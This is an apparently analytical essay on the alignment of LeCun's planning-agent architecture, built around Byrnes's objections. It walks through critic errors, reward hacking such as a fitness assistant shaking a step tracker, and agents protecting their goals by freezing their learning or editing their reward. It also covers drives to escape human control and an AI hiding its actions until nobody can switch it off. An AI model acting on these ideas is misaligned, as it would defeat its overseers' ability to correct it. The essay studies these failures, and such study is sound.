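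Innate signals in animals vary widely with bodily state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) gives the examples of food, which is more pleasant when an animal is hungry, and warmth, which is more pleasant when it is cold. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) models this by making the value of an outcome depend on what the body needs. A robot's fixed cost could work the same way, making a charging dock much more valuable at 5% charge than at 95%. Its critic would then need the charge level as an input and experience at many levels. Otherwise, its predictions would be wrong whenever the battery was unusually low.

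Trapped priors wouldn't arise in LeCun's design as he describes it, because the critic's prediction doesn't feed into the intrinsic cost. If the critic predicts a cost of 3 and the robot incurs 0.7, the memory stores 0.7. Even with bootstrapping, the real cost enters every training target. Simple avoidance can still occur in this design, and an agent that understood its own training might even stay away from some places on purpose.

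## The argument that the critic, not the fixed cost, governs behaviour

An agent of LeCun's kind has to choose an action before it knows what the action will cost, so it goes by a prediction. The argument that the critic is really in charge starts from there:

1. The agent carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost.
2. Past the lookahead horizon, the prediction comes entirely from the critic.
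3. So wherever the critic and the fixed cost disagree about what lies past the horizon, the critic decides what the agent does.

Suppose plan X has a cost of 2 within the horizon and the critic predicts another 10 after it, while plan Y has a cost of 3 within the horizon and the critic predicts another 4. Without discounting, X's predicted total is 12 and Y's is 7, so the agent picks Y. If the critic is right about X but Y's later cost is actually 15, Y's total cost is 18, which is 6 more than X's.

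LeCun's agent uses predicted cost only while it is planning. It can also act on a trained policy that copies the planner, and then it uses neither the critic nor the fixed cost. A policy can even depart from the critic it trained with, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran straight through the wall where their critic's prediction peaked.

The conclusion is also too strong, because only errors that change the ranking of the plans affect the choice. If the critic had predicted 10 for Y, it would still have been 5 too low, but Y would have scored 13 and the agent would have picked X.

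### What a longer horizon changes

Suppose the later costs are spread evenly over ten steps, so that Y incurs a fixed cost of 1.5 at each step while the critic predicts only 0.4. Each extra step the planner simulates replaces 0.4 of predicted cost with 1.5 of fixed cost, while the score of X stays at 12.

| Extra steps simulated | Y's cost from the fixed function | Y's cost from the critic | Y's score | Choice |
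|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Y |
| 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | Y |
| 4 | 9 | 2.4 | 11.4 | Y |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2 | 12.5 | X |
| 10 | 18 | 0 | 18 | X |

If the world model predicts the states correctly, the fixed cost starts to govern behaviour at the fifth extra step, although the critic is still wrong about the other five.

Control can also shift more abruptly. If Y costs nothing for nine steps and then 15 at the tenth, and the critic keeps predicting 4 until then, Y scores 7 at every horizon short of the tenth step. A planner that looks nine steps further ahead does no better than one that looks no further. KataGo had this problem with deep traps.

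### Byrnes's objection to LeCun's design

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) disputes LeCun's claim that his proposed agent would be controllable and kind. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make it so.

Some of his objections concern the drives themselves. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to secure a power supply that people can't withhold. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to escape human control. He doesn't think removing these drives would solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and even a robot that only wanted to design a better solar cell would have reason to keep itself running.

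LeCun hopes that social drives will counterbalance the selfish ones, but he describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how engineers would build them. In Byrnes's version, people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score the frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the scores. The designers would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

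The questions already leave room for disaster. People strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the robot for it, might get top marks on every one. But Byrnes's main technical point is that the design now has to generalise correctly in two places:

- The frozen network has to score scenes unlike the frames that people labelled.
- The critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has experienced.

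The agent's search makes both problems adversarial. Byrnes imagines an AI that gets a low cost from watching films of happy people, starts making such films itself, and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost much further because they exploit errors in the frozen network. The critic's problem arises when the agent chooses among a very wide range of plans. If the critic wrongly assigns a very low cost to some strange plan, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find it.

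Only the second of these is a divergence between critic and cost. Suppose a doctored film makes the frozen network output −10 where a human rater would have given 0. A critic that predicts −10 for watching the film predicts the cost correctly, and every viewing confirms it. When the critic misjudges a plan, carrying out the plan at least produces evidence of the mistake.

Byrnes calls the critic's half of the problem *inner alignment*, which he defines as whether an imagined plan's appeal to the AI tracks the plan's expected future intrinsic cost. This definition leaves out that the planner in LeCun's design applies the fixed cost directly to the states it simulates. The cost assigned to those states depends on how the frozen network generalises, not on how the critic does.

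The experiments support the mechanism he describes. When Liu and colleagues let a planner keep improving its plans, the gap between predicted and real distance almost doubled, and opponents trained against KataGo found positions that its critic badly misjudged. But the experiments don't test his larger conclusion, that the agent would end up with strange motives and quite possibly seek power. That conclusion depends on an agent that can invent technology and plan around people, which is far more than a simulated robot in a maze can do.

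Byrnes sees some promise in penalising plans that are too unfamiliar. But he expects the obvious versions of this penalty to cripple the agent's ability to learn new things, which is much of the reason for building the agent.

He also suggests in a footnote that designers might not need to solve the two problems separately. If they could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could directly compare what it favours with what they want, without a perfect intrinsic cost. Langosco and colleagues ran a much cruder test of whether the coin affected the CoinRun critic's predictions. They didn't need access to the critic's inner workings, but they had to know that the coin was worth checking. Reading a critic directly could find faults that nobody had thought to test for. It would be less useful when the behaviour comes from a policy that has diverged from the critic.

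### A cost that the agent has never incurred

In July 2026 Byrnes gave an example of a fixed cost that is written correctly but has no effect. He argued that in most model-based reinforcement learning, a component of the reward function that has never fired does not influence what the AI wants now. A sufficiently capable AI might then delete the component before it could fire.

Suppose a robot's fixed cost includes 20 for injuring a person, and the robot has never injured anyone. A shortcut through a crowd has a cost of 4 before counting injuries and a 50% chance of injuring someone, so its true expected cost is 14. The critic predicts 4 because its training data contains no injuries. If the safe route has a cost of 6, the robot takes the shortcut because its predicted cost is lower.

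LeCun's agent has two protections that most such agents lack. If its simulation reaches the crowd and predicts the injury, the planner applies the fixed cost component even if that component has never been triggered before. The memory can also hold simulated states, so the critic could learn from simulated injuries before any real one occurs. An agent that must learn its reward model from experience has neither protection. Byrnes's claim therefore applies to LeCun's design only when the injury lies beyond the planning horizon and has never appeared in the critic's training, either simulated or real.

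The deletion is more speculative. A critic that predicts the same cost with and without the component gives the agent no reason to remove it, so the agent would have to work out that the component might one day interfere with its present aims. Deletion also gains nothing within the planning horizon, because the planner scores every simulated state, including those after the deletion, with its current cost function. The agent would also need access to a module that LeCun wants to close to all modification. Calling the module immutable doesn't settle whether anyone could keep it closed to a very capable agent, which is a question about computer security.

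### Guardrails and proposed repairs

LeCun wants safety guardrails to be among the hard-wired terms of the intrinsic cost, where learning can't weaken them. He has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers do through continual refinement. He also doubts that intelligence by itself produces a drive to dominate.

The strongest point in favour of his guardrails is that they can penalise a plan before the robot carries it out. Suppose plan Y would break a guardrail within the horizon, adding a cost of 100. Y then scores 107 instead of 7, and the critic would have to predict a later cost below −91 for Y to beat X. Designers could rule that out by setting a minimum for the critic's predictions. A large enough fixed penalty inside the horizon can therefore outweigh any optimistic error by the critic.

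A fixed cost can act as a guardrail only if the world model predicts the violation, the cost detects it, and the configurator doesn't change the cost's weight. This approach suits limits on motor force or temperature, which designers can write as formulas. A guardrail against distressing people would need a network trained to recognise distress, which would introduce Byrnes's problem of the frozen network.

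Replying to Byrnes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) proposes changes to the architecture, including an "Altruism Controller". H-JEPA is LeCun's hierarchical version of the world model. The controller keeps statistics on how far the agent's plans are driven by concern for people and how far by power, resources or curiosity. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving energy might dominate when a robot plans the movement of its arm, and people's happiness when it plans its day. If a plan for the day suddenly appealed mainly because it gained resources, or the situation was entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

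The controller could catch a change in what motivates the agent's plans, but it would miss many errors in the critic. Suppose 70% of a typical daily plan's advantage over the alternatives comes from benefits to people. If the critic wrongly predicts that a harmful plan will delight everyone, that share might rise to 90%, and the plan would look unusually beneficial.

Leventov would also add critic components trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics, mathematics and psychology. A commenter on his post objected that this was too vague to turn into code, even if only one person's standards counted. Each new component would give the planner another trained predictor to optimise against. Leventov doesn't claim his design is provably safe, and says "all bets are off" if the robot can tamper with itself, since it could then alter the intrinsic cost too.

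A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out two ordinary failures. The critic might never converge to a good estimate of future cost, even on familiar states, and the actor might never learn to choose what the critic rates best. The second matters more for the claim that the critic governs behaviour, because if the actor pursues something else, neither the critic nor the fixed cost governs what it does. An actor that searches afresh for each action is less prone to this than a trained policy, though its search can still miss the plan the critic rates best.

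### Mistaking a prediction for a cost

An agent that treats a critic's prediction as a cost in itself can go wrong even if the critic is always right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse the equivalent mistake with rewards in a world of three states. A waiting state gives no reward. From there the agent can try to reach a stepping stone, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. The stepping stone gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to a goal that gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the waiting state. The agent can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

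With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The stepping stone's value is about 97 higher than the waiting state's, because the goal is one step away.

Suppose the agent maximises a score made of 97% reward and 3% value, with value measured from the waiting state. Staying on the stepping stone scores 1.9 per step, and making round trips scores 1.0. The agent therefore stays on the stone forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these figures, any weight on value above about 2% causes this.

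Marklund and colleagues prove that in this world any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. They don't prove this for other worlds, but they expect trouble wherever the agent can't revisit the rewarding states often and can easily linger just short of them. They cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

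LeCun's formula for scoring a plan can lead to the same mistake because it adds the critic's output at every simulated step. For example, an agent on the stepping stone might look three steps ahead with a perfect critic. Translated into rewards, the formula gives about 288 for staying and 200 for going on to the goal, so the agent stays, makes a new plan and stays again, even though the critic's divergence is zero throughout. If the formula used the critic only for the last state, staying would score 95 and going on 101, so the agent would move.

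The confusion could also enter the frozen network that Byrnes imagines. People who judge a scene often respond to what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps by the reward they anticipate, but the learning method assumes that they count only immediate reward, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. A network trained on such judgements and installed in the intrinsic cost would therefore be a critic rather than a cost, and because the network is frozen, further training could never correct it.

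### Whether a trained agent aims at its reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a related argument about reward itself in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He says that reward changes an agent's network, but that the trained agent does not necessarily try to get reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot might later work out what the button does, but its training never reinforced thoughts of the button, and pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

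Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. He is answering the common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The CoinRun agents are a good example, because the coin they were trained to fetch always lay by the right-hand wall.

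His thesis supports the view that what an agent has learned drives its behaviour, but in September 2023 he added a note clarifying that the essay concerns methods such as PPO when they adjust a policy directly, without a world model.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that planning agents are exceptions. The main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which searches a tree of moves and scores positions with a value network, as KataGo does. Turner replied that searching with an evaluator trained on a reward doesn't make the whole system optimise that reward. He said he would agree if most of the search's power came from applying it directly to the reward, but that in AlphaZero it doesn't. Gwern answered that with enough search the tree reaches the ends of games, so actual results replace the network's estimates and its errors no longer matter. On this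 view, the network only stores approximate answers that the search would otherwise have to work out.

Gwern's argument holds for unlimited search, which no program has. In the five game positions where KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions, the network's error determined the move, even though the rules of the game define the fixed objective exactly.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a discussion thread, addressed this dispute. One answer describes AlphaZero as optimising a mix of predicted reward from the value network and actual reward from simulated games played to the end. That description fits its predecessor AlphaGo better, since AlphaZero no longer played simulated games to the end. LeCun's planner can also fairly be described as using a mix, since it adds the fixed costs up to the horizon to a prediction of the costs beyond it.

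Another answer in the thread disputes Turner's thesis even for agents without a planner. A simple network with no input learns to choose the left of two levers because it gives reward, and it keeps choosing left if the experimenter swaps the levers after training. A network with a memory, trained in the same way but given its recent rewards as input, can learn to switch after about five failures without further training. So a method that never plans can produce an agent that pursues reward. The second network can switch because of its reward input. A critic that received recent costs as input might similarly learn to discount its old predictions when costs were higher than expected, but LeCun's description doesn't include such an input.

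By December 2025, Turner thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce it spontaneously. This has little relevance to LeCun's agent, because its planner applies the cost function whether or not training has taught it to reduce cost. Turner's argument applies much better to the agent's policy network.

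### Two meanings of "governs"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "govern", which can mean choosing the next action or shaping the critic over time. Suppose that each time the agent carries out plan Y, the critic moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the real later cost of 15. The agent picks Y six times, at an extra cost of 6 each time. By then the prediction has risen from 4 to 9.2, so Y scores 12.2 and the agent switches to X.

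The critic's error caused all six of those choices, so it explains why the robot took Y this morning. The fixed cost determined what the critic learned from them, which explains why the robot stopped taking Y.

If governing behaviour means choosing the next action, Byrnes is right about plans whose main consequences lie past the horizon, as long as the critic's errors differ enough between plans to change their order. He is wrong about violations that the agent can simulate, because a large fixed penalty can outweigh the critic's prediction. If governing means shaping the critic, the fixed cost governs, but only through the costs the critic is trained on. For example, after the switch to X the agent stops trying Y, so the critic's prediction for Y stays 5.8 too low.

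LeCun's guardrails depend on both the fixed cost and the critic. Within the planning horizon, they can block an action directly. Beyond it, they work only if the critic has already learned, from simulation or experience, to predict the cost of violating them.

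## Whether experience brings a wrong critic back to the fixed cost

An agent tends to choose actions whose cost its critic underestimates, so it tends to see evidence that those predictions are too low. Suppose the critic predicts 2 for an action that really costs 10, and each try moves the prediction halfway towards the actual cost (a learning rate of 0.5). Three tries would raise the prediction to 6, 8 and then 9. If the critic correctly predicts 7 for another action, the agent switches to that better action after two tries, even though its prediction for the first is still 2 too low.

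Byrnes argues that a critic's errors of generalisation usually correct themselves if the agent never stops learning. The agent takes the action its critic overrated, the reward updates the critic, and the situation is no longer unfamiliar. He made this argument in the comments on his post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), which criticises a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They proposed agents that learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards built from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Byrnes was replying to a commenter who thought such an agent would more likely go wrong because its critic generalised badly than because someone had written a bad reward.

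In his examples, learners find what the fixed function rewards, even when it looked unlikely at first. A chess program that learns early on to protect its queen can still discover queen sacrifices. People 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, but their descendants invented both, and both strongly trigger innate rewards. In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he adds the example of a mouse that learns to associate a smell with cheese, then quickly unlearns the association once the cheese stops coming.

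### What self-correction needs

The argument depends on several conditions. The table shows what the same four predictions would be for an action that does 10 units of harm if one of those conditions failed.

| What goes wrong | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 6, 8, 9 |
| The agent never takes the action | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| The harm doesn't register as a cost | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| The first try wrecks the agent | 2, then no more learning |
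| Each try is a new variant, and corrections don't carry over | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| The learning rate has fallen to 0.01 | 2, 2.08, 2.16, 2.24 |

When a critic is too optimistic about an action, the agent usually tries it, and the resulting experience can correct the error. However, TD-MPC2's critic kept overrating actions that its policy network favoured but its planner didn't take. Pessimistic errors are harder to correct because they lead the agent to avoid the experience that would reveal them.

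For experience to correct the critic, the fixed cost must also register the harm. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a spider that has crawled out of sight. Evolution could build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not a hidden one. An animal that learned only from this circuit would find that shutting its eyes stopped the penalty, and would come to treat hidden spiders as harmless. A critic that predicts later costs would stay somewhat wary, though, if hidden spiders often came back and bit. Byrnes thinks brains solve the problem with a learned model that recognises the thought of a spider and triggers a real innate penalty.

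In the commenter's more abstract version, someone might conclude that all sentient minds matter, or that only minds of flesh and bone do, and the innate reward would contradict neither conclusion. Byrnes partly disagreed, because he thinks the belief alone that a computer program is suffering can trigger an innate reaction. Experience could settle the question only if LeCun's intrinsic cost had some way to respond to such a belief.

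Some mistakes leave no opportunity to learn. Byrnes himself makes exceptions for an AI that copies itself to another computer and one that edits its reward function. The edited function would score the edit favorably, so further experience would reinforce the mistake. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* argues from such cases that continual learning makes little difference, since everything an agent has experienced so far is its training and whatever it does next is a test. It cites a simulated agent that never stops learning and is rewarded for chopping trees. The agent learns to chop as fast as it can and wipes them out. The trees eventually grow back and the agent recovers, but it couldn't have if they had stayed extinct.

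Both positions accept that an irreversible act prevents correction, but they differ over how much weight such acts deserve. If 1% of an agent's misjudged actions are irreversible, Byrnes is right that mistakes usually correct themselves, yet an agent that misjudges 100 actions has a 63% chance of taking at least one it can't undo. For a laboratory robot, that may mean a broken arm, but an AI with access to its own servers could end the whole process of correction with a single such act.

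A correction may not spread far enough. After retraining, KataGo could beat the opponent that had exposed its error about rings of stones, but the next opponent beat it with a slightly different ring. A correction can also spread too far, as when a robot that falls on wet stairs starts avoiding dry ones too.

Finally, experience can correct a critic only if the critic keeps learning. The CoinRun agents kept running past the coin in tests because their training was over, and many deployed systems have also stopped learning. Byrnes explicitly has in mind agents that learn for as long as they operate. Even then, the learning rate trades speed against stability. At the doorway where one passage in ten brings an intrinsic cost of 10, a critic with a rate of 0.5 jumps from 0 to 5 after an accident and falls back to 0.6 after three safe passages, although the true average is 1. A rate of 0.01 would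 keep the prediction near 1, but the critic would need 69 tries to halve an error.

### Avoiding an experience on purpose

Someone who has never smoked may refuse cigarettes because she expects to enjoy them and doesn't want to start craving them. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. The agent avoids certain situations because it foresees that the reward there would change what it wants. A person with a spider phobia also avoids the evidence, but she does so because she expects the spider to be unpleasant, not to protect her present desires. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, uses the term *exploration hacking* for something similar. Byrnes finds that name too negative, since the avoidance can protect desires the programmers like as well as ones they want to correct.

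LeCun's agent could avoid experiences that would correct its critic only if its world model predicted the agent's own learning. Suppose the critic assigns a cost of 5 to each day that a workshop stays dirty, and the agent predicts that visiting another site would retrain the critic to ignore dirt. After the visit, it would leave the workshop dirty for ten days. The present critic therefore adds 50 to the cost of the plan, so the agent stays at home and the critic remains uncorrected, even though the learning algorithm has no fault.

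Byrnes's example of a critic overriding a fixed reward is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug because her learned values outweigh her innate reward for taking it. Some people also, in effect, change the reward to match their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. The example is less clear than Byrnes suggests, because addiction also brings innate costs such as withdrawal and illness. A critic that predicts a high future cost for the drug may therefore be right. Its prediction would diverge from the innate cost only if taking the drug lowered that cost in total over a lifetime.

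There is a more general argument that agents will resist changes to their goals. Byrnes imagines a man leading a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because, once content, he would abandon the campaign. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the distant future, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about.

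An AI could protect its goals more directly than a person can. It might lower its own learning rate, build a successor with different update rules, or inspect updates and reject them before they took effect. LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must be immutable wouldn't prevent this, because an agent could set its critic's learning rate to zero without changing the intrinsic cost. The critic would then stop learning from that cost.

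Byrnes considers goal protection a very strong default but not a certainty. An agent with goals about the distant future may also have desires that lead it to accept or even seek changes to those goals. People resist what they call brainwashing, yet many are glad that their values changed as they grew older, and call it wisdom. He concedes that they may be rationalising something they couldn't have prevented. An AI might also want to block an update but be unable to. One commenter replied that ordinary people are a poor guide to a far more intelligent AI, because they don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter added that researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, had tried and failed to design a stable motivation system without an incentive to protect its goals.

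Both sides are extrapolating. The workshop example shows that a planner needs only foresight and a fixed way of scoring the future to protect its critic, which supports calling this protection a default. The argument doesn't show how strong competing desires would have to be to overcome that default.

### Too much updating and too little

The discussion so far has treated a smaller divergence as an improvement, which is true only if the fixed cost is a good one. One of Byrnes's objections to Silver and Sutton's proposal concerns a fitness assistant whose reward depends on the steps recorded by a wearable tracker. The assistant could raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

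Suppose that persuading the user to go for a walk has a fixed cost of 3, and using the paint shaker has a fixed cost of 0 because it greatly increases the step count. The critic has learned only that cost is high when users sit still, so it predicts 8 for the shaker, and the assistant suggests walks. If the assistant then tries the shaker twice while exploring, at a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction falls from 8 to 4 and then to 2, and the assistant starts to prefer the shaker to the walk. The divergence has shrunk from 8 to 2, but the user no longer gets any exercise.

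A comment by Byrnes on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes the same distinction with a harsher example, in which the AI forces its user into endless cardio training. Learning corrects the critic, and the AI lets the user go, only if the expected reward doesn't arrive.

Designers might therefore stop the critic's learning while its predictions are still sensible. In the example, if the critic were frozen while it predicted 8 for the shaker, the system would never choose the shaker. But the critic would also keep predicting 3 for a walk after the user had broken an ankle, even if the fixed cost included pain and was now 9 for the walk.

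*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this dilemma. If the critic keeps updating, it comes to exploit the flaws of the fixed function, but if updating stops, the AI is left with whatever it wanted at the time, which depends partly on the order in which it happened to learn things. Byrnes worries more that, after updating stops, the ideas behind the AI's desires will keep changing, because the AI must keep learning about the world to be useful. An AI that wants people to flourish will eventually consider an action that fits some senses of "flourish" and violates others, such as talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person would consult her moral feelings about the new case, but the AI might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

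In LeCun's design, a frozen critic's outputs can still change if the perception module keeps learning, because the module's embeddings of the same situation change. To prevent this, designers would have to freeze perception too, or keep translating new embeddings into the old form.

Standard remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early, rely on a model learning the simple, correct pattern first and the flaws later. Byrnes doubts this holds for motives. An AI may well learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught has an immediate, visible effect. He thinks any useful pause in learning would have to be selective, as in his account of compassion, where learning pauses when nobody is present. The commenter who brought up MIRI's failure also objected that "over" and "under" suggest a safe middle, when an agent can have both problems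 at once.

### Values that come from culture

Another reply to the post questions whether innate rewards are the source of the values worth keeping. On this view, people learn much of their morality from culture, through the same predictive learning they use to learn about the rest of the world. They then extend it by reasoning until they come to feel it. The commenter's example is utilitarian concern for all suffering, which hardly anyone held before the 18th century. For most of history, people saw slaves suffer without objecting, so innate compassion alone can't have been enough.

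Byrnes answered that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He also thinks that every moral movement draws on some innate feeling, which would explain why people take up compassion for distant strangers as a cause but not trees having an even number of leaves.

The disagreement matters for a design in which the critic is meant to learn norms from other people. If the commenter is right, an agent could learn good values that its fixed cost doesn't reward, and continued training on realised cost might gradually remove them, as it did the prediction of 8 for the paint shaker. If Byrnes is right, such values would last only where the cost includes something like a wish for the approval of admired people. The history of slavery shows that innate feelings permit very different moralities, but it doesn't show that culture can sustain a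 morality without any support from those feelings.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes now mostly favours letting updates continue, since human societies already live with the risk this brings. He says he had repeatedly rejected one approach because of one half of the dilemma, then its replacement because of the other. He hopes that a capable AI would use foresight to preserve the values it cares about, but such goal protection would preserve bad values just as well. He also withdraws a connection he had made between pausing updates and kindness. He now says that pausing alone produces phobias and aversion to risk, and that kindness depends on the reward responding to the right thing.

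### Keeping the critic tied to realised cost

If the fixed cost is sound, designers can look for the critic's mistakes rather than only wait for them to correct themselves, most easily by comparing its predictions with the costs that follow. LeCun's agent computes its own cost at every step, so it could do this without human labels. If the total cost of a run has a standard deviation of 3, the average of 36 runs has a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to detect an average divergence of 1. Rare errors take far more runs to find, with about 3,000 needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000.

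The choice of runs matters as much as their number. Liu and colleagues (2026) found the widening gap between predicted and real distance by carrying out plans that the planner had heavily optimised, and a check on random plans could have missed it. The predictions must also be compared with the costs that actually followed, because a critic can closely match its bootstrapped targets and still be far from the true future cost, as on the combination lock. Training the critic on realised outcomes can also correct the error, and in ByteDance's 2025 experiments it improved a language model's score on competition problems.

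These checks cover only what the agent does anyway. To find errors elsewhere, it has to visit states where its critic is uncertain, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose a robot has ten trips left and its familiar route costs 5 per trip. A new route is equally likely to cost 3 or 7. If the robot tries the new route once and then keeps to the cheaper one, its expected total is 41 instead of 50. If the bad outcome costs 30 instead of 7, the expected total rises to 52.5, and the robot should keep to the familiar route.

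The agent could first simulate the doubtful route and apply its fixed cost to the predicted result. This is safe, but only as reliable as the world model. Disagreement among critics can help locate errors, but not errors they all share. Selecting situations in which the agent does badly avoids that limitation. The 2025 work on minimax regret did this in grid worlds and got better results than training on random levels. However, the selection requires an estimate of how well the agent could have done, and mistakes in a grid world do no harm.

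A critic must be retrained when the agent's behaviour or perception changes, even if it was accurate before. After a change of policy, the costs in memory are still correct for each state, but the sequences of states come from the old behaviour, so the critic must be trained on new runs. The ByteDance team improved results by pretraining the value model, which supports fitting a critic to the policy it will be used with. Retraining on failed attempts also helped in Sommer and Schilling's 2026 work, but they updated the world model and the planning network, so their result is weak evidence about retraining a critic.

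When the perception encoder changes, designers should check the cost module's output before retraining the critic. They could keep raw sensor recordings with known costs, such as one of a half-charged battery with a cost of 0.5, and pass them through the new encoder. If the cost module now returns 0.75 for that recording, they should repair its input first.

None of these measures would stop the assistant from using the paint shaker, because its predictions about that match its realised cost. People would have to notice the behaviour, switch the system off, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and expects it to work for a good while. He thinks it will fail once an AI can plan well enough that it treats being switched off as an obstacle and hides what it is doing until nobody can correct it.
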